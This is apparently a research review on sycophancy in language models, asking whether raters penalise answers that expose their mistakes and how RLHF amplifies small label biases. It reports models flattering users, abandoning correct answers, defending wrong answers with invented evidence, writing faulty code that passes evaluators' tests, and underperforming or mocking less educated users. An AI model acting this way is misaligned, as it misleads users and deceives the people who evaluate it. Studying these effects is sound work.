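
| Version | Correct on general knowledge, without pressure | Correct on misconceptions, under pressure | Accepted the user's assumptions |
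|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% |

The versions were about equally good at answering general knowledge questions when nobody disputed their answers. They differed mainly in how readily they changed their answers when someone did.

Two hundred people then each discussed three policy proposals with one of the versions: stricter content moderation by social media companies, a standard four-day working week, and a government ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated the assistant on five-point scales. After adjustment for topic and participants' initial opinions, the accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points lower than the default for respecting the participant's viewpoint, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. It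 also scored lower than both sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction.

These ratings don't show that people preferred false answers. The accuracy scores come from a separate test, so participants never saw the accuracy-first version defend a fact that another version gave up. Questions about the four-day week have no correct answer, so an assistant that argued back could at most expose a weak argument, not a factual mistake.

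Tone is a serious alternative explanation. The accuracy-first version was instructed to be respectful, but also to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. An assistant that held its position just as firmly but more politely might have done as well as the default.

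Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply reward agreement in proportion to how much they receive, since the strongly sycophantic version should then have scored highest. That version lost far more accuracy than the default did, with no measurable gain in approval. One possible reason is that the default already agreed with people a great deal. Another is that the ratings had little room to rise, since the default averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction.

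Participants became less confident in their own opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the default. This is the closest thing to a sign that they felt threatened. Losing confidence can be unpleasant, and people may have blamed the assistant for it. But a good counterargument should make some people less confident, and participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version.

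In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant. This is closer to the situation in the wounded-pride hypothesis, because the assistant criticised something participants had just written. But the published results from this study concern the emails, and the ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust all come from the policy discussions.

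The emails suggest that participants used the criticism. They added an average of 14.7 words after feedback from the accuracy-first version, 8.9 after feedback from the default and 6.7 after feedback from the mildly sycophantic version, although only the difference between the accuracy-first and mildly sycophantic versions was statistically significant. The final emails, which another AI model graded, didn't detectably differ in quality. People can act on feedback even if they feel insulted by it, so their revisions are weak evidence of whether they would have given it a good rating.

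Talking about politics with a sycophantic AI may also make people harder to correct later. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that such conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People who had become more certain would find corrections harder to believe, so they would reject more of them even if pride played no part. The finding concerns beliefs rather than ratings of corrections, so it doesn't test whether pride also matters.

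### Flattery that people see through

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found that combining praise with agreement can backfire, which we wouldn't expect if people simply liked whatever made them feel good. They asked 224 people to discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. Each version began by giving both sides of the debate, then either moved to the participant's view or continued to give both sides, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone.

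Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, with higher scores out of 7 meaning that it seemed more sincere.

| Tone | Continued to give both sides | Moved to the participant's view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Participants found the complimentary chatbot less sincere when it also changed its position to agree with them, and this lower sincerity was associated with lower trust. The pattern reversed when the chatbot's tone was neutral. People seem to have taken agreement as an honest opinion when the tone was neutral, but as an attempt to please them when it came with compliments. The statistical evidence for this pattern is fairly weak (p = 0.033), and the differences are about half a point or less.

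The compliments made the chatbot seem more like a real person to talk to, which was associated with greater trust. But a rater who notices flattery may prefer the answer that disagrees. This could explain why the strongly sycophantic version in Naveed and Fain's study did no better than the default, although participants didn't rate it as significantly less trustworthy. A penalty for correction could therefore be harder to detect when the alternative is crude flattery than when it is an answer that agrees calmly.

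Sun and Wang also measured how annoyed people felt, which the other studies did not. Participants reported how irritated, angry, annoyed and disturbed they were, and whether they had found themselves looking for flaws in the chatbot's responses. The combined score for these answers averaged 2.75 when the chatbot kept giving both sides and 2.09 when it moved to the participant's view. The lower annoyance partly explained why people considered the agreeable chatbot more reliable and were more willing to use it again.

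This supports one step of the wounded-pride hypothesis, since it connects a bad feeling about a machine's answer to a lower opinion of the machine. But the bad feeling was probably not self-threat. Participants made no factual mistakes for the chatbot to expose, and the chatbot that annoyed people had only listed the advantages and drawbacks of driverless cars. People can be annoyed that a chatbot won't take their side without feeling less intelligent. Sun and Wang interpret the annoyance as reactance, which is resistance to pressure on one's freedom to think or act.

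An irritated rater who searches a correct answer for flaws will sometimes think they have found one, so their irritation could be mistaken for disbelief.

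## How a bias in labels grows during training

Anthropic's labels showed only a slight preference for agreement, at most 56 wins in 100. Training can still turn a slight preference into a large change in what a model writes, because developers train the model to score highly rather than to copy the split among raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens. The paper studies agreement with users' false beliefs, but its main theorem covers any bounded measure of behaviour, including whether an answer exposes a rater's mistake or ignorance.

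### How training changes the mix of answers

Training begins with a base model that can already answer questions. Given the window question a hundred times, it might produce 50 answers that correct the user and 50 that agree. Developers want higher scores, but a model that pursues the score alone can lose abilities it already had. They therefore aim for the highest value of:

average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the base model

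The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the base model's. The number β is the optimization pressure. The smaller β is, the more the penalty for divergence counts relative to the reward, and the closer the model stays to the base model.

The model that does best on this measure gives each answer a new probability:

new probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

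Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This ideal kind of training makes some of the base model's answers more common and others rarer, but adds no new answers.

Let g be any bounded measure of behaviour, such as 1 for an answer that agrees with a false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that:

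change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is positive if, among the base model's answers, those with more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights. For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the base model's answers that have the behaviour, m₁ is the average weight of those answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. The behaviour spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. Under weak pressure, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so whether the behaviour spreads depends only on which group has the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can determine whether it spreads.

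### From raters' choices to a gap in reward

Optimization can enlarge a gap in reward between two kinds of answer, but it cannot create one. When the reward comes from preference labels, the gap has to come from pairs that contain one answer of each kind.

Shapira and colleagues summarise these pairs with a mixed-pair bias statistic. For one prompt, imagine pairing answers that have the feature with answers that lack it, in the proportions in which the base model writes them. If P is the probability that a rater picks the answer with the feature, the statistic is:

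B = average of log[P / (1 − P)]

The quantity inside the average is the log-odds. It is 0 when raters split evenly, 0.20 when 55% of them pick the answer with the feature, and 2.2 when 90% do.

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward model has enough labels and flexibility to match those choices, B equals the gap in average reward. A positive B then means that the reward model gives higher rewards, on average, to responses with the feature, and a negative B means the reverse.

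Because B is specific to each prompt, it can be positive for users on both sides of an argument. Raters who favour agreement may prefer an answer that supports a ban when the user wants one, and an answer that opposes the ban when the user doesn't. Balancing the political views in a set of prompts will not remove this bias.

The link between B and the reward gap is looser when raters are inconsistent. The Bradley-Terry formula requires log-odds to add up, so if one answer beats a second by 0.2 and the second beats a third by 0.3, the first must beat the third by 0.5. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which raters' choices break this rule. On average the raters lean towards agreement, with a B of 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower than correction.

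They also prove that the sign is right if B is larger than ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. For a B of 0.20 and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the average error would have to be below 1.8 percentage points. The sign may well be right even if the error is larger, but the proof guarantees little about small biases.

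### A small penalty for exposing answers

Shapira and colleagues do not discuss answers that expose a rater's limitations, so applying their theorem to such answers extends their work. The figures here are invented.

Suppose half of the base model's answers to a prompt are exposing answers, and they lose 55% of their comparisons with other answers, a log-odds gap of 0.20. If the answers are otherwise equal, each exposing answer scores 0.20 less than each of the others.

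At β = 5, an exposing answer has e^(−5 × 0.20), or 0.37, times the weight of any other answer. Out of 100 answers from the base model, the 50 exposing ones count as 18.3 and the other 50 still count as 50. After training, exposing answers therefore make up 18.3 out of 68.3, or 27%. The table shows this share at different pressures, including for base models that expose the rater more often.

| Optimization pressure (β) | Base share 50% | Base share 95% | Base share 99% |
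|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 94% | 99% |
| 5 | 27% | 87% | 97% |
| 10 | 12% | 72% | 93% |

If the base model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, training reproduces the raters' split of 45 to 55. Stronger optimisation pressure widens that split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which developers maximise reward with no penalty for diverging from the base model. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, the model will always give that one.

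A β of 10 is a reasonable value, since Shapira and colleagues analysed reward scores at values from 1 to 100. But real training stops before it reaches the ideal solution, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The table therefore shows how much a small penalty could grow, and the actual growth in any particular model may differ.

These figures can hold even when the answers differ in other respects. If clarity, for example, varies just as much among answers that expose a mistake as among the rest, its effect cancels out. A consistent difference in merit does change the figures. Suppose again that answer A to the window question leads answer B by 1 on its other merits but loses 0.2 for exposing the mistake. With an evenly divided base model and a β of 5, training would raise the share of answers like A to 98%, compared with 99% without the penalty. A small penalty therefore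 has the most effect when the answers are otherwise close in merit.

The discomfort also matters less when few raters feel it. If raters judge a stranger's prompt, perhaps only one in ten will have privately shared the mistake. Suppose those raters pick the exposing answer 45% of the time and the rest split evenly. The exposing answer then wins 49.5% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.02, and a β of 10 lowers the exposing share from 50% to 45% rather than to 12%.

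### What public reward models favoured

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took questions from tests such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's mistaken view. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. In other prompts, the user expresses doubt about the model's first answer and asks whether the model is sure.

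For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The supportive answers had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The rate was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

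The researchers then tested whether the gap predicted the effect of optimization. They used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger optimization. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. The researchers had measured the gaps on a different model's answers, so this tested the prediction on new answers.

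Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead, so a tiny gap in scores can have a large effect. If half of a model's answers exposed the rater and all of these scored just below all the others, the best of four would be an exposing answer only when all four were, about 6% of the time. Real answers differ in many other ways, so the two groups' scores overlap and the effect is weaker.

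For most prompts, responses that corrected the user scored higher on average, so optimization should often reduce sycophancy. Yet Shapira and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than the model it started from. This fits the idea that training amplifies agreement, but the two models can differ for reasons other than the measured gaps in score.

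The reward gaps may also partly reflect style. The instructions to support the user probably produced warmer, more encouraging answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts were also odd. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which leaves little to correct. The scores also cannot distinguish hurt feelings from disbelief among the original raters.

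### A penalty for agreement

A developer who can't remove the bias from the labels can adjust the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty, λ, from any answer that agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ

λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers that agree and answers that don't. If ordinary training would not increase agreement, λ is 0 and nothing changes. Otherwise, the penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at the base model's level. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree no more than the base model does, the resulting model is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It should therefore keep most of what a model would learn from the labels about other things.

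The equivalent correction in the invented example would penalise answers that don't expose the rater. The formula gives a λ of 0.20 at every β, which exactly cancels the raters' penalty and brings the share of exposing answers back to 50%. But the correction cannot repair a fault the base model already had, so if the base model agrees with 40% of users' false beliefs, the corrected model will too.

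Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts. It keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not test their correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

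Penalizing agreement requires a reliable way to detect it. Developers could use another language model, train a small classifier, or look for signs of agreement in the model's internal activity. But users often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. For example, someone who believes that glass slowly flows might ask about old windows and be told that the panes are indeed thicker at the bottom and that glass is a fascinating material. A detector could easily fail to flag that answer, although it leaves the false belief in place. Training would then make such answers more common, because they avoid the penalty.

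The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, and the cases that are hardest for raters are probably hard for a detector too. A penalty designed for answers that expose a user's mistakes or ignorance would have a further problem, because a program can detect a correction of something the user wrote but not a gap in knowledge that the user never revealed.

### When a bias in the labels fails to spread

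A reward model can give a lower average reward to the kind of answer that wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of the answers that spare the rater's feelings each beat an exposing answer 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so evasive that they win only 1% of the time. Sparing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs overall. But their log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the typical answers and −4.6 for the evasive ones, which average to −0.09, so exposing answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that a few strong losses can outweigh many mild wins even when the answers raters favour win nearly all the time.

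This offers little protection if the pressure is strong. In the same example, training favours the sparing answers once β passes about 0.1, because it discards the evasive ones and makes the other sparing answers more common. At a β of 1, the share of exposing answers falls from 50% to 43%.

Strong pressure can also make corrections more common. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 1, while 19 corrections in 20 score 0 and the other, which is unusually clear and tactful, scores 5. The average correction scores only 0.25, so weak pressure increases agreement. At a β of 1, however, the excellent corrections have so much weight that corrections rise from half of the answers to about three-quarters. Shapira and colleagues describe the same kind of reversal in general terms. If raters dislike most corrections but love a few, a model that can write the good ones may learn to correct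 people more often.

If a model always gives the same kind of answer, training has nothing to reweight. The factor p(1 − p) in the formula is largest when a behaviour appears in half of the answers and is zero when it appears in all or none. In the table, a β of 5 lowers an exposing share of 50% by 23 percentage points but a share of 99% by only 2. A model that corrects a well-known myth almost every time will probably continue to do so, but training can more easily change its behaviour where its answers vary, for instance in whether they point out a mistake that the user didn't ask about.

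Finally, some rewards don't depend on raters, so raters' feelings can't affect them. For example, a program can score the answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with the known solution. If the user's guess is wrong, the model is rewarded only for giving the correct answer, even though this shows the user's mistake.

### How much training still depends on human comparisons

Much of the training after pretraining now relies on checkable rewards. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast, host Nathan Lambert says that reward models were the main target of reinforcement learning in 2022 but no longer are. He thinks some human preference data is probably still in use, but guesses that synthetic data plays a much bigger role.

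*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes this order of priorities. The main reinforcement learning stage uses verifiable rewards, and a separate stage trains the model on software engineering. RLHF comes afterwards, to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people. Timbers, a researcher who worked with Lambert on open models, says on Interconnects that this traditional RLHF stage brought large gains. He suspects other developers dropped the method partly because it went out of fashion, rather than because careful tests showed it was unnecessary.

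*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that NVIDIA researchers left mathematics and competitive programming out of RLHF because the reward model might be less reliable there than automatic checks. In early experiments, adding mathematics prompts lowered performance on an AIME mathematics competition test by 2%. When developers separate training this way, a penalty for answers that expose a rater's limits would mainly affect explanations, advice and conversation, where no program can easily settle which answer is better.

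An AI judge often replaces a conventional reward model, and many of these judges learn from human comparisons. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a judge on HelpSteer3, its public collection of human preferences, along with synthetic safety data and votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture of data. Its judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring and ranking them, and it compares every pair of answers that the model writes for a prompt. A fixed set of human choices can therefore influence any number of new judgments.

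Arena visitors usually judge answers to their own questions, which is author-coupled labelling, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes rewards more sycophantic.

A judge model could strengthen or weaken a bias in its training labels. If it is rewarded for predicting which answer a person chose, and the two answers are otherwise equal, its best policy is to pick the more popular kind every time. A 55 to 45 split among raters would then become 100 to 0 before the main model's training began. But a judge that has to reason about each answer's merits may ignore a dislike that raters never stated.

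Some developers use far fewer human judgments. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with a judge guided by rubrics, which are written criteria for a good answer. The model being trained also acts as the judge, and generalises from what the company calls a minimal set of human annotations. A bias in such a small set would be easier to find, because people could check every item, but each item would also have more influence.

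Rubrics can be learned from human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes training a model to write criteria for judging research reports. The model learned mainly from human preferences, supplemented by an AI model's ratings of the rubrics. The best versions matched people's choices between reports about 65% of the time. If people had marked down reports that made them feel ignorant, such a model might have learned to write a sensible-looking rule against specialist detail.

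Developers can also avoid collecting new labels by using someone else's reward model. In one stage of training for *Rufus-Air* (2026), researchers took prompts from a public preference dataset but didn't train on its human labels. They scored the model's answers with an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so their model could still pick up any bias in those scores.

Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, can pass on a bias in a similar way. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and then taught a single model to match their probabilities for each next piece of text. If one specialist had learned to avoid embarrassing people, the final model would tend to do the same, even though this step uses no preference labels.

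The largest companies still pay people to compare model responses, and Anthropic, for example, uses crowd workers. In his textbook, Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 for six weeks of preference data a smaller one, and says teams probably waste millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model. Companies would be unlikely to spend this much if they thought the labels made no difference.

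Teams that can't afford this often rely on public data or other teams' reward models. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections as the largest recent sets of human preferences released for training models. A bias among the people who labelled them could therefore reach many models whose developers hired no raters.

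## Effects on honesty, sycophancy and the display of ability

If raters do penalise answers that expose their ignorance, a model trained on their labels could avoid the penalty in several ways. When asked the window question, it could agree that the glass has flowed, or explain that medieval glassmakers produced uneven sheets without mentioning flowing glass. It could also correct the user gently, or leave out the physics when the user seems less educated.

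### Tact and dishonesty

A model can be tactful in how it states the truth, but it is dishonest if it leaves the user with a false belief about something they asked or said when it had the information to correct it.

By this standard, a model that agrees with a user that glass flows is dishonest if it gives the right explanation to people who ask without offering a theory, but mistaken, not dishonest, if it gets the question wrong for everyone.

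Softening a correction is tactful as long as the reply still corrects the mistake. "Old panes do look as if they have sagged, but glass doesn't flow" is as honest as a blunt reply. "Some people would dispute that" is less honest because it presents a settled question as open.

Silence about the mistake is harder to classify. Many users would work out from the uneven sheets that their theory was wrong, and would be spared some embarrassment. Others would accept that the sheets were uneven and still believe that glass flows. The answer misleads those users by omission, even though every statement in it is true. This hardly matters with window glass, but it matters a great deal if someone mentions in passing that they take two medicines that are dangerous together.

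Simplifying an answer for someone with less schooling is good teaching if the answer is accurate, but giving that person a less accurate answer than the model would give someone else is not tactful.

Raters who value the truth but dislike being shown up would mainly encourage accurate answers that don't mention the user's mistake. Suppose a base model gives three kinds of answer equally often. A plain correction is worth 1, an accurate explanation that ignores the user's mistaken theory is worth 0.9, and an answer that agrees with the theory is worth 0. Raters subtract 0.2 from the plain correction because it exposes the mistake. With these invented figures and an optimization pressure (β) of 5, ideal training would produce the following mix.

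| Answer | Share without the penalty | Share with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake plainly | 62% | 37% |
| Explains accurately, ignores the mistake | 38% | 62% |
| Agrees that glass flows | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The penalty makes silence the most common answer but makes agreement only slightly more common. A gentle correction that halved the penalty would score 0.9, the same as silence, so training on these raters' preferences might also teach a model to correct people tactfully.

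Disbelief, by contrast, would directly raise the score of the answer that agrees with the rater. Tests of sycophancy usually count how often a model adopts a user's false claim, so they are better at detecting the effects of disbelief than those of wounded pride.

### Where giving way comes from

Testing a model before and after each stage of training can show whether preference labels cause sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text. Others had undergone supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and some of these had also undergone preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of answers ranked by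 people or AI judges.

The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions and added a sentence that named a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how far the sentence moved the model:

gap = log P(the model's own answer) − log P(the suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and answer B a probability of 10%, the gap in log probability is 2.1, and a push of 1.5 towards B leaves its own answer more likely. If the probabilities were 50% and 25%, the gap would be 0.7 and the same push would make B more likely. A model can therefore change its answers less often without being any harder to influence.

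Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One, deference to a claim in the prompt, appeared in every base model. These models moved further towards an answer when the prompt attributed it to a professor than to a stranger who was nearly always wrong. Later training changed the size of such differences, but their direction stayed the same in 196 of 200 comparisons. Some of the effect isn't deference, because a sentence that merely listed the answer as one of the options moved models at least half as far as the professor's statement did.

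The window question contains a false claim, so it invites this kind of sycophancy. A model may tend to say that glass flows before any rater has judged one of its answers.

The other kind is giving way when a user objects. After a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers, while every later checkpoint gave way more often than its base model. The released models changed more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones. Naming a wrong option had a larger effect than simply objecting. In the later checkpoints, "I think the answer is X" changed 12–52% of correct answers when it came before the question and 61–100% when it came as a reply.

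Giving way when a user objects is closer to what the wounded-pride hypothesis predicts, since standing firm shows the user that they are wrong. But the behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before the models had trained on any preference pairs, so preference data did not start it in these models. Preference data can push the behaviour in either direction. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave way most and preference optimization reduced the problem, but in OLMo 2 each later stage made it worse.

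Raters' tastes could still have had an indirect influence. OpenAI says the example answers it uses for fine-tuning come from humans or existing models, and an existing model may have learned from preference labels. Human-written examples could also teach a model to back down without any influence from raters, because the writers may have the assistant apologise when a customer complains.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about which stage of training produces such behavior. According to Yao and colleagues, Genadi and colleagues found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, and Blank and colleagues found that the tendency to give way grew mainly during preference training. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties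 to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but cautioned against applying this finding to other models.

Yao and colleagues also read only the first letter of each multiple-choice answer, and they tested fairly small models that did not reason before answering. A current model that checks its work after an objection might keep its answer more often.

### What user ratings did to GPT‑4o

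Human ratings contributed more directly to the April 2025 update to GPT‑4o. OpenAI reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, fresher data and better use of memory.

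In OpenAI's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thinks user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour more agreeable answers. Its account doesn't compare the update with an otherwise identical one without the ratings, so it's unclear how much they contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

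OpenAI does not say what the primary signal consisted of. If it came partly from paid raters' comparisons, those comparisons were limiting the sycophancy that users' own ratings encouraged. This would fit the worry that having people rate replies to their own messages encourages sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. None of the evaluations used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

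The faults OpenAI describes mostly concern feelings and decisions rather than facts, which suggests that users liked being affirmed more than they liked not being corrected. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company called the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". Such support goes beyond tact, because telling someone that a poor business plan is brilliant misleads them about the plan.

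### Looking more capable than the model is

If raters mark down answers that make them look less competent, a model should learn to hide some of what it knows. But raters who can't check an answer may teach the model to seem more capable than it is. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this second effect with small models on two tasks.

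In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests. The researchers compared the models' output before and after RLHF without telling evaluators which was which.

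The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on general preferences from the Arena website and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
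|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. After training, the reading models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators thought to run. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so they had a reason to look for mistakes. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

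This fits Anthropic's labels, in which raters favored authoritative answers. It also makes it less likely that people have a strong general dislike of machines that seem clever, since evaluators who felt that way should have resisted the more persuasive model. But the evaluators were judging correctness rather than stating a preference, and they hadn't committed to an answer that the model could prove wrong, so any tendency to penalize a model for exposing their mistakes had little chance to appear.

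Later evidence on larger and newer models is less direct. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied a model's lead for its chosen answer by 2 to 20, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 89%, well above the share they got right. This mismatch between probability and accuracy has not gone away since 2024, although a high probability on an answer letter is not the same as confident prose. Training on labels from people like those who scored GPT-5's refusals far below its invented answers would also discourage a model from admitting ignorance.

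A model could learn both to exaggerate and to conceal its ability, since sounding sure of its own claims and keeping quiet about the user's mistakes might both earn approval. A developer who checked only whether the model seemed more or less capable overall could miss both effects.

### Answers that change with the user's education

The clearest test of whether a model holds back is to ask it the same question for different users. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) did this with three models from 2024. They put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question, without telling the models how to use it.

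In one experiment, the biographies differed in education and country but were otherwise very similar. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science exam questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
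| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus did much worse when the user was a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant difference with these biographies, though it lost two to three points for less educated users with another set. Llama 3 did worse with any biography than with none, and among American users it did better when the user was less educated.

Tact can't explain these lower scores, because a model that was only simplifying its wording could still have picked the right option. The scores don't look like an attempt to protect users' pride either. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users.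 One began, "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words".

Raters who disliked feeling stupid are unlikely to have rewarded that. Imitation is a more likely cause. Base models learn what kind of text tends to follow different kinds of speakers, and later training may not have removed the association. The researchers did not test the models before and after preference training, so they cannot confirm at which stage the problem began.

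The wounded-pride hypothesis doesn't clearly predict that models will give less educated users simpler answers. These users may make more mistakes that an answer could expose, but specialists have more pride at stake in their own field. If hurt pride led specialists to rate corrections lower than other people do, a model should learn to defer to people who seem educated.

*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes an experiment that altered the internal activity of Llama-2-13b-chat so that it treated the user as more or less educated. In each of 1,000 conversations, the model had solved a school arithmetic problem and the user confidently insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave in 62% of the time with no alteration, 97% when it treated the user as educated, and 39% when it treated the user as uneducated. An equally large alteration in a random direction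 made no difference.

The experimenter also tested the reverse case, in which the model was wrong and the user was right. Without any alteration, the model accepted the correction 86% of the time. The rate was 99.5% when it treated the user as educated and 64% when it treated the user as uneducated. It seems to have given more weight to educated users' claims whether or not they were right, much as Yao's base models did with professors' claims. That is reasonable when a claim is hard to check, but the model could easily have redone the arithmetic. Credibility explains the pattern without assuming that raters were protecting their pride, though the evidence comes from one old model on one task.

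### Warmth training without raters

Training a model to sound kinder can make it less accurate even when no rater is involved. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies from 3,667 conversations with people, making the style warmer but keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

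The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on four tests, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and disinformation. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, and rose to 11 when the user stated a false belief. It was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

Apart from one small model on one test, the warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the cold versions did about as well as the originals or better. The mistakes therefore seem to have come from the warmth rather than the extra training.

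These models appear to have picked up a habit from human writing, where people who want to comfort someone often soften or avoid unwelcome facts. A web summary of the published study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response". That reply softens the answer without correcting the false claim, which could do serious harm in an emergency.

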